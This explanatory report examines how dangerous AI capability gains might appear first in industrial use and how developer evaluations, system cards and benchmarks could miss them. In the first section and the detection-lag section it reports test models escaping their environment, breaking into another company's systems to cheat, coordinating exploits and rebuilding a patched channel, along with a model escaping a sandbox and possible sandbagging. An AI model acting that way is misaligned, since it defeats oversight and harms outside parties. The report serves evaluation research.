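# Detecting dangerous AI capability gains that appear first in industrial use

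## What is a dangerous capability gain, and how do developers look for one?

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe, large-scale harm, such as finding software vulnerabilities at scale or helping someone make a biological weapon. The tests focus on a few threats that the developers choose in advance. Companies in other industries use the same models to design chips, look for new materials and run supply chains, with private data, specialist software and computing budgets that outside testers seldom have. A large new ability could appear there first, and the engineers who saw it would have no reason to tell anyone.

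### Capabilities and the hands they are in

A capability is what a system can do when someone makes a serious effort to elicit it, while a propensity is what the system tends to do in use. A model that refuses questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them for a user who gets past the refusal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a model that is dangerous because it obediently helps a malicious user. Capability and propensity can also compound each other. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment. Without being instructed to, they had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

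CSIS considers a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, an impressive skill may not be dangerous, and the danger depends on who has it. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a person without centrifuges or fissile material, but it may considerably help a state with a civilian nuclear industry. Studies in biology suggest that help with planning doesn't necessarily carry over to laboratory work. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants then found that using mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed multistage laboratory work.

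Users of the same model can also get different systems. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and gave vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. Users then make their own additions. A model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, can matter as much as the model itself. So a capability gain, meaning a rise in what an AI system can do, may come from a new model or from giving an old one new tools, new data or a larger computing budget.

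Gains can be quick. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of hacking contest, in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI attributed the recent progress particularly to models working longer on their own. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, so they can't show whether this was a jump, meaning a gain much larger than the previous trend implied.

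### How an assessment works

Most large developers now follow roughly the same routine. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes it in some detail. OpenAI's work on its model Astra in the summer of 2026 is a convenient example because the company published its reasoning as it went.

Developers and outside experts first write threat scenarios that describe who might do what harm, by what route, and where a model would help. The developer then lists its chosen threats in a safety framework, a published document that states which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, counts twelve companies with such a document.

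OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). In each category, a model is rated High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI also lists areas that it studies but does not yet track, including long-range autonomy, nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but in November its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) still rated the new models by the 2025 categories and levels.

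Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July 8) has separate thresholds for known and for novel chemical or biological weapons. A third threshold covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where a system with wide access could carry out sabotage. A fourth covers automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, and Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. Of these fields, it currently evaluates only AI research, because it believes this work probably suits current systems best, is easier to assess, and could by itself bring on the other threats quickly.

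Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated April 17. The previous version, from September 2025, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, the acceleration of AI research, and models that resist human control. In some domains, version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels below the existing Critical Capability Levels. According to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the tracked levels trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk is significant but not yet critical.

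Next the developer needs a threshold, which is written as a description of what a model can do rather than as a score. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is whether a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to do what would otherwise take one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. No benchmark measures that directly, so someone has to argue from the test results whether the model meets the threshold.

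The tasks vary widely in cost. The Frontier Model Forum describes three approaches. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill, such as troubleshooting in a wet laboratory, that experts think attackers need and lack. The most expensive, threat simulation, has people attempt a harmless version of a large part of the attack, with and without the model. In each case the answers must be new to the model, or the test measures memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in its training data. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a private version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in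 the Chrome browser. For biology, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model had to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can through prompting, tools, further training or more attempts. Testers usually want safeguards removed, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, several variants, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates access to October 26, preliminary findings to October 30, the final report to November 13 and public release to November 17. The 18 days between access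 and the final report were a short time to find the best the model could do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a determined user can draw out of it.

A low score can mean a weak model, a refusal or sandbagging, and the Frontier Model Forum advises checking which. This problem is growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, and worries that its slightly lower scores on some biology tests might reflect sandbagging. High scores need interpreting too. On the private V8 set, Astra beat the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin, and during the test it found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Human experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped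 the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and it chained several flaws in the operating system to go from ordinary user to full control.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, after a few days of evaluations, that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that it had. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

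### Three industries

None of the three frameworks lists chip design, materials or logistics as a separate threat, although Anthropic's mention of energy and robotics comes close.

A chip begins as a written description of what the circuit must do, in a language made for hardware. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into logic gates, places millions or billions of them, routes the wires between them and checks timing and power. Engineers spend much of the schedule on verification, using simulations and proofs to find mistakes before tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacture. Fixing a mistake found later can take months and, on an advanced chip, cost millions of dollars for new masks. The design is often the company's main asset, the factory supplies its process data under a non-disclosure agreement, and EDA licences commonly forbid customers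 to publish performance comparisons. A list of the bugs an AI tool had found would also show attackers where to look.

Materials discovery is the search for a substance with a wanted combination of properties, such as a battery electrolyte that conducts well and does not burn. There are far more possible compositions than anyone could make, so researchers first compute properties, using approximations to quantum mechanics or faster models trained on such calculations, and make only the best candidates in the laboratory. They use the measurements to guide the next round. Firms keep quiet about successes because publishing before filing for a patent can destroy the claim to novelty, and about failures because a record of ten thousand failed recipes would save a competitor years.

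Logistics planners decide what to buy, where to store it and how to move it. A single van with twenty stops can visit them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and real planners must also account for thousands of vehicles, delivery windows, drivers' hours and uncertain demand. Optimisation software searches for a plan that is cheap enough and still works if a ship is late or a road is closed. Such a plan reveals a firm's suppliers, customers and costs, and which warehouse or port the firm could not do without.

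In all three fields, a proposed answer can often be checked or scored by a program called a verifier, such as a circuit simulator, a property calculation or a cost function. A model can then try thousands of answers and keep the best, which is one of several ways an ability might increase when a company uses the model.

### The worry, and the lag

What an AI system can do depends on the model, its scaffold and tools, the data it can draw on, and the computing budget for each task. A safety assessment tests the model with one combination of scaffold, tools, data and budget, within a few weeks, on tasks based on threats such as hacking. A chip company using the same model has a different combination, improves it for as long as that is profitable, and applies it to other kinds of tasks. The company's system may therefore be able to do more than the assessment found.

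A developer's test results may well still be an upper bound on what customers can get from a model. Testers get models before customers do, switch off safeguards and bring in specialists. OpenAI's published Astra results came from a configuration with special cyber access, which ordinary customers do not have. A firm that runs last year's model with every filter on and a quickly built scaffold has a weaker system than the testers had, so the worry that dangerous capabilities will appear first in industrial use does not apply to it.

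The people who first see a capability gain may also not be the ones whose job is to assess its dangers. Suppose an AI agent finds overnight a design flaw that a verification team had missed for a month. The engineer tells a manager, who takes it as good news for the schedule. Neither is responsible for asking whether the agent could also find exploitable flaws in another company's chip. The developer's safety staff are, but they usually work for a different company, though METR's list of companies with safety frameworks includes Amazon and NVIDIA, which do logistics and chip design themselves. The Frontier Model Forum says that observing earlier models in deployment may provide insights about capabilities, but this requires someone in a position to observe them.

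The detection lag is the time between a capability first existing in a deployed system and someone responsible for safety learning of it. In that time, someone has to see the capability at work, someone has to recognise what it means, and the news has to reach a person who can act on it. The second step can fail even inside an AI laboratory, as it did when OpenAI saw a capability in its models and treated it as a maintenance problem. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI discovered this when the activity caused an outage. It patched the immediate holes and resumed training, and within days the agents had rebuilt the channel they used to coordinate.

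Earlier warning gives people more time to respond, but how much that helps depends on how fast they can act. In software, they can act relatively quickly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which those who protect systems can find and fix weaknesses before the means of attack spread. For instance, the two zero-days from the V8 test were already being reported to the software's maintainers before Astra's release. A developer can also tighten its own safeguards. After the August 7 finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, so responding to a false alarm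 would use substantial resources. Safeguards in biology take longer to change. The US government has a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, one of the few points at which a digital design must pass through somebody else's hands. CSIS noted in mid-2026 that an update to the framework due in August 2025 was still unfinished. A few weeks' notice may be enough to fix a browser, but updating a rule like this one requires a year or more.

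## What engineering work do present tests cover, and what do they leave out?

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document describing its tests and what it concluded from them. The cards from autumn 2026 include few tests of engineering work other than software. Researchers elsewhere have built public tests of chip design and other engineering work, but the tasks are much smaller than those at companies, and the scores are hard to interpret.

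### A count of the tests

The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, lists nearly every test. The card includes 53 tests or measures of what the model can do, counting variants of one benchmark as a single test and excluding tests of conduct, such as refusals, bias and honesty.

| Purpose | Subject | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Judging danger | Chemical and biological weapons | 7 |
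| | Cyberattack | 4 |
| | Automated AI research | 4 |
| | Hiding actions or evading safeguards | 4 |
| | Influence campaigns | 1 |
| Describing general ability | Office work, law and computer use | 8 |
| | Software engineering | 7 |
| | Life sciences and organic chemistry | 6 |
| | Mathematics, physics and scientific computing | 3 |
| | Web research, exam questions and puzzles | 3 |
| | Health | 2 |
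| | Charts and computer-aided design | 2 |
| | Languages | 2 |

None of the 20 tests for danger involves designing a chip, finding a new material or planning a supply chain. Three of the 33 general tests include related work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out through the command line, including physics simulation, computer-aided design (CAD) and making programs run faster on graphics chips. BenchCAD also tests CAD. Scientists based the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science on research work, and some of the tasks are in the physical and engineering sciences.

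Materials science has no test of its own. The closest are a test of organic chemistry and one task in FrontierSWE, a software benchmark. That task is to translate Quantum Espresso, a program for calculating the properties of materials, from one programming language to another, which tests programming rather than the search for materials. Operations planning has no separate test either, though the eight tests of office and professional work may well include some. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, included Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business, but the September list does not include it.

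The gap matters most for Anthropic's threshold on automated research, which covers AI and other fields such as energy and robotics. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because it had not seen AI double the pace of Anthropic's own AI progress over a sustained period, and because the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. A model that had doubled the pace of work on batteries or robots would still be below the threshold by those two criteria.

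OpenAI's cards contain less about general ability. The first 70 pages of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are mostly about conduct: refusals, resistance to manipulation, health advice, alignment, and whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning. The assessment of dangerous capabilities begins on page 71. November's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has seven groups of capability tests: three for biology and chemistry, two for cybersecurity, and two for AI self-improvement.

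One of the biology tests is slightly broader. According to Turner, who quotes the November card, a model taking OpenAI's exploratory EUREKA-Bench has to invent prediction methods in computational biology, for subjects including enzyme function and molecular properties. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy on results the model has not seen, and grades its novelty separately. The company's reason for the test is that scientific creativity might open dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate".

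When a developer builds a model for a particular industry, it tests the model on that industry's work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a specialist life sciences model and includes tests of medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research. OpenAI lists these under beneficial capabilities, separately from the eight tests it uses to judge biological and chemical danger.

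The companies' announcements do include hardware. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a circuit board and a car transmission among its examples of what the model can produce by operating a computer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during pre-release testing. These demonstrations show that a model can do something, but without a score, nobody outside the company can tell how much better it is than its predecessor or how many attempts failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the Anthropic system card under headings such as biological threats, autonomy, cybersecurity and influence campaigns, so the card's risk assessment apparently has much the same outline as September's.

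### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when scores are so near the top that a better model can hardly score higher. This has become common, as Astra's results show. Besides scoring 100% on ExploitBench, Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems) and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a reasoning test), according to OpenAI.

ArXivMath, a set of problems from recent mathematics papers, has little room left to measure improvement. With tools, Mythos 5.1 solved an average of 46 of the 49 problems (93.88%), so even a far better model could solve only three more. If the problems are a random sample of research questions, the standard error of that score is about 3.4 percentage points, and a perfect score would be less than two standard errors higher.

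Saturation has already affected a safety judgement. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on a simulated influence campaign. The score fell in the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people.

Tests can stop being informative well below 100% if developers only check whether a model has passed a threshold. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, the threshold is the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. If a later model scored 0.95 on all three, the result would be the same, because both models are above every threshold.

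Developers replace tests when models score too high for the tests to show further gains. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) for this reason, and had earlier introduced harder conversations for its refusal tests. The maintainers of ArXivMath take new problems from new papers every month. These changes make further gains measurable, but they interrupt the record of scores over time. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from earlier cards with current ones, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about CursorBench, a programming test that has changed version. Evaluators need an earlier trend to recognise a jump in capability, and a test in its first year doesn't provide one.

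In September, models still scored well below the maximum on the engineering tests in Anthropic's system card. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mythos 5.1 scored higher, at 60.9%, perhaps because its looser safeguards interrupted less of the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific and engineering work, the score more than doubled from 24.7% for Fable 5, released in June, to 52.6% for Fable 5.1, released in September, with a standard error of about four points on each. This result on a public test is fairly good evidence that gains outside the named threats can be detected. But neither of Anthropic's two reasons for its judgement on automated research is based on this result, so a gain can appear in a system card without affecting the card's conclusions about danger.

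### Public tests of engineering

Most public tests of AI in chip design ask a model to write or repair Verilog, a language for describing circuits. AI systems already score near the maximum on the older tests. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAGE, a team of AI agents built for this work, passes more than 95% of the tasks in VerilogEval, a standard test. It attributes these high scores to the simplicity of such tests, whose modules (self-contained blocks of a design) are 10 to 76 lines long.

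ChipBench, from January 2026, has three parts. In the first, the model writes 44 Verilog modules, including nine from open-source processors. They average 62 lines and 439 logic cells, compared with 16 lines and 31 cells in VerilogEval. A program compares each answer with a correct version on more than 1,000 random inputs and on hand-picked cases. The second part has 89 modules, each with a deliberately inserted bug. The model is told that there is an error but not where it is, and in one version of the test it also gets a record of the circuit's signals, as an engineer would.

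In the third part, the AI has to write reference models of the same 44 circuits in each of three other languages, which makes 132 tasks. A reference model is an ordinary program that predicts what the circuit should output, so engineers can check the real design against it. Verification engineers write these models, and firms employ between one and five verification engineers for every design engineer.

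Claude Opus 4.5, the best general model that Yu and colleagues tested, passed 30.74% of the Verilog tasks. It scored between 13% and 16% on reference models in Python (the paper gives two figures). MAGE scored 37%, down from 95% on the older test. Models generally did 5% to 20% better at debugging than at writing new modules.

ChipBench covers much less than a real chip project. Yu and colleagues say that industrial modules typically exceed 10,000 lines, about 160 times the average in ChipBench. The test uses free simulators to check whether the logic behaves correctly, while a company must also meet timing and power limits that depend on a factory's private process data. For designs made of several modules, Yu and colleagues asked models to write only the top level, because every model failed when asked for the whole hierarchy. That was sensible for comparing models in January, but it means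 ChipBench will not detect the first model that can write the whole hierarchy.

*Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?*, by Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), tests work that is closer to ordinary maintenance. Their benchmark, Phoenix-bench, which they published in May and revised in November, has 511 repair tasks from 114 public code repositories. An agent must navigate a whole project, locate the fault and write a patch that makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before. The researchers tested four commercial agents, and eight open-source agent designs with four underlying models.

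The same agents did 37% to 58% worse on Phoenix-bench than on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs. Zou and colleagues attribute the drop to the way hardware bugs spread along signals through many modules that run in parallel, whereas agents used to software tend to stop at the file where the symptom appears. Telling an agent exactly which files to change raised the success rate by only 1.4%, because the agent then broke files that needed no editing. One round of feedback from the test log, which contains information about both where the bug is and what a repair must achieve, raised it by 42% to 45%.

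Companies have logs from every simulation they run, so the score without this feedback probably understates what an agent could do for a chip company. On the other hand, the designs are public, some may have been in the models' training data, and the tasks run on a free simulator. The bugs also come from public repositories, where somebody has already found and fixed them.

*Toward Engineering AGI*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, covers a wider range of work. Its benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields: operating systems, computer architecture, control systems, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analog circuits, robotics and signal processing. A model might have to design a controller that keeps a tank at the right temperature. Because a task like this has infinitely many good answers, EngDesign runs each design through a simulation and scores how it performs, with partial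 credit for meeting some of the requirements.

OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34.38% of the tasks. One model passed 69% of the robotics tasks and another passed 47% of those in digital hardware, but none passed any of the five analog circuit tasks. In the main experiment, a model submitted its design without first seeing how it performed in the simulator. The average task description was about 780 tokens (word fragments), or roughly a page, while a real specification can run to hundreds of pages. Thirty-four tasks need licensed commercial software such as MATLAB or Cadence, which is an obstacle even for a university test, so Guo and colleagues released the other 67 separately for anyone to run.

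None of these scores is a good guide to what models can do in December 2026. EngDesign's scores come from early-2025 models, and ChipBench's best general model dates from late 2025. Scores on Terminal-Bench-Science rose between June and September, so it would be rash to cite the older scores of 31% and 34% as evidence that AI is weak at engineering.

Real engineering work is harder than these tests in some ways and easier in others. Real designs are larger and depend on information that outsiders lack, but companies can give a model that information, along with better tools and much more computing power. At medium effort, Fable 5.1 cost $3.53 a task on CursorBench. A company for which one mistake costs millions could spend thousands of times as much on a single problem and use a verifier to sort the results. FrontierSWE allows longer runs, in which the strongest models often work for close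 to 20 hours on a task, but it covers only software.

All three engineering benchmarks also grade answers against requirements that someone has already met. A model that found a much better circuit would get the same full marks as one that matched the correct circuit. So the benchmarks can show whether a model has caught up with engineers, but not how far it has surpassed them.

### What safety arguments assume

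A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe. Many safety cases rely on tests, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies two premises that such arguments often need. The first is that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it doesn't show in tests. The second is that evaluators will see weaker, precursor capabilities before dangerous ones develop.

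Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can establish a lower limit on a model's capability but never an upper limit, so failing to find a dangerous capability does not show that a model is safe. Testers have no principled way of knowing when they have drawn out a model's best performance. On CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

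Industrial use threatens this premise most directly. Much like the Naptime researchers, a chip company with its own simulators and years of bug reports can take an existing model and build something better around it. The premise has even less support in chip design or materials than it had in hacking, because the system cards contain no scores for those fields.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that for misuse by people, testers need only do better than potential attackers, and may have advantages such as access to models without safety training. In their view, testers can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state with money and specialists. A large engineering company's resources are closer to a state's than to an amateur's, and what it gets out of a model is some indication of what a well-funded attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart also say that future models may depend less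 on scaffolds and specialised tools, in which case a plain test before release would come closer to what users can achieve.

Evaluators may not get the warning they expect before a dangerous capability appears. The step from precursor to danger may take less time than the interval between tests, or one improvement may produce both at once. Anthropic released new versions of Fable in June, September and November, about 12 and then 10 weeks apart. Between releases, a company using the model can improve its scaffold every week, and the developer's next test will examine a new model rather than that company's system. Industrial use doesn't make warning signs less likely and may well produce more of them, but an engineer sees them, not the evaluators who are expected to.

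### Does every industry need a test?

Developers can reasonably reply that their tests cover ways of causing harm, and that skill at designing chips can cause severe harm only by some route, such as finding flaws that an attacker could exploit or speeding up AI development. If the tests cover hacking and AI research well, they should catch the dangerous part of a gain wherever else it appears. With a few weeks before release and a limited number of specialists, a developer would do better to improve those tests than to add one for warehouse work. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests for misuse can work in principle if the testers find every route an attacker could use, but they consider it extremely likely that current tests miss some.

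Mythos 5.1 provides limited evidence about the value of targeted tests. Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model, more than doubled its predecessor's score on Terminal-Bench-Science. Yet biologists who had tried to plan attacks with both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the new model as no more helpful than the old one. This may support targeted tests, because a large gain in scientific work brought no increase in the danger the biologists were looking for. But their ratings also didn't reflect that gain, so if it had mattered for some threat that Anthropic doesn't test, the tests for biological weapons would not have revealed it.

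The reply therefore depends on the list of threats being nearly complete. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that it is, because testers can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and models may develop abilities unlike those of people. The developers seem to share some of this doubt. OpenAI built EUREKA-Bench partly because it could not say where scientific creativity might lead, and Anthropic has not yet tested for automated research in energy or robotics. A few engineering tests, hard enough that models don't reach the maximum score, would partly fill these known gaps without requiring a test for every industry.

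Targeted testing is probably sufficient for gains that arrive with the model and serve a threat already on the list, and it is much cheaper than testing every trade. More tests before release would do less about gains that customers add later with their own data and tools. Even with a perfect list of threats, someone would have to run the tests again on the customer's system to detect those gains.

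## How could a capability appear in a company's own use before any test shows it?

A company can get more out of a model than the developer's testers did by having a program check the answers, making many more attempts, connecting its own engineering software, adding private data, putting experts in charge, or letting the model run for weeks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured several of these effects by keeping the model the same and adding one thing at a time. Some additions made almost no difference, while one increased the length of task a model could complete about sevenfold. The gains tend to be largest where a program can check whether an answer is right.

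### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a well-documented example of a general model combined with a verifier. Google used it on its own data centres and chips. In December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a preview that let other companies apply it to their proprietary data. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which is easiest to follow on a small problem, such as fitting 26 circles of any size into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

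1. **Seed program.** An engineer supplies a complete program that solves the problem, however badly, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. For the circles, it might simply arrange them in a grid. The engineer also writes the verifier, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. Here it checks that every circle is inside the square and that none overlap, and then adds up the radii.
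2. **Sampled prompt.** AlphaEvolve keeps scored programs in a database. It draws one as a parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background that the engineer has provided, such as equations or papers.
3. **Proposed change.** A language model reads the prompt and proposes edits to the parent program. The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.
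4. **Automatic scoring.** AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the verifier on the new program. Easy tests can come first, so that bad programs drop out cheaply. A single evaluation can use around 100 hours of computing.
5. **Selection.** The new program enters the database with its scores. Later prompts favour high scorers, but the database also preserves variety, so that the search does not settle too early on versions of one idea.
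6. **Repetition.** The cycle repeats, typically thousands of times, and the engineer takes the best program.

AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum on the circle problem from 2.634 to 2.6358. For many mathematical problems, it evolved programs that search for an answer instead of evolving the answer directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer found so far.

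*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, reduces the system to two parts: a generator, which introduces variation, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides. Without the evaluator, AlphaEvolve has no basis for keeping one program rather than another. Mistakes would enter the database as easily as improvements, and later prompts would build on them. Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automatic evaluator the system's main limitation, because it excludes problems that require experiments by hand. A language model can grade some qualities, such as simplicity, but Novikov's team did not optimise the system for this.

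A verifier with loopholes also causes trouble, because a long search is likely to find them. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data. Their verifier rejected any program that gave wrong results on random inputs or weakened the encryption, then timed the rest on real chips. A programmer still reviewed the winning program before it went into use, because automatically checking that new code is equivalent to the old remains an unsolved problem.

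Researchers disagree about how much the evolutionary part matters. Novikov and colleagues removed components of their system one at a time and tested it on two mathematical problems. Results got worse when they gave the model the same seed program every time instead of its best programs so far, and also when they left the background out of the prompt. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, with two much simpler methods. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. The simpler of the two generated many independent programs with a model and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other gave the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

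Both simple methods still scored every program automatically, so the verifier seems to matter more than the design of the loop around it. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) supports this for small models that write code. An automated search for better ways to arrange such models repeatedly produced a simple loop of writing, running and fixing code. The best arrangement it found solved an average of 98.2 of 164 problems, compared with 94.0 for a hand-made loop. That difference is about the size of the random variation between runs.

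*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so companies don't need Google's software to search in this way.

### What a hundred attempts can miss

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in every 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, chance of seeing at least one success. A company that makes 10,000 attempts with the same model has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%, chance, and can expect about ten successes. After 100 failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%, which is 30 times the true rate.

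The company gains nothing unless it can find the ten successes. At an hour per answer, a person would need about five working years to check all 10,000. A program could do it much faster, but it has to be accurate. If it accepts 1% of the wrong answers, about 100 will pass along with the ten right ones, and engineers can still check those 110 by hand. If it accepts 20% of them, the engineers have about 2,000 answers to check.

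This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, the chance of success may be zero for some problems, and then 10,000 attempts are no better than 100. It can also depend on how the user asks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more general formula in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where each prompt *i* has its own probability *pᵢ* of producing a given behaviour. The probability of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). They found that a few highly effective prompts often account for much of the risk. A company whose engineers discover one of those prompts may need far fewer than 10,000 attempts.

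### How much each addition is worth

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared several of these additions on the same models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold. They raised the token limit, let models submit new answers, and in half the runs told the model whether each answer was right. They also calculated the effect of splitting one long run's budget across ten short runs. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

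| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Retries without feedback | Retries with feedback | Ten short runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

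Feedback made the gain from retries 2.7 times as large on Humanity's Last Exam. It also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but the differences on the other three benchmarks could be due to chance. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. A larger token budget added little on the two software benchmarks, partly because evaluators already use large budgets there, up to about 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro.

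The HealthBench results show what the verifier contributes. Ten short runs did much better than one long run, but the score counts a success if any of the ten answers was good. A user without a verifier would have to work out which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then, with no verifier to stop them, replaced it with a worse one.

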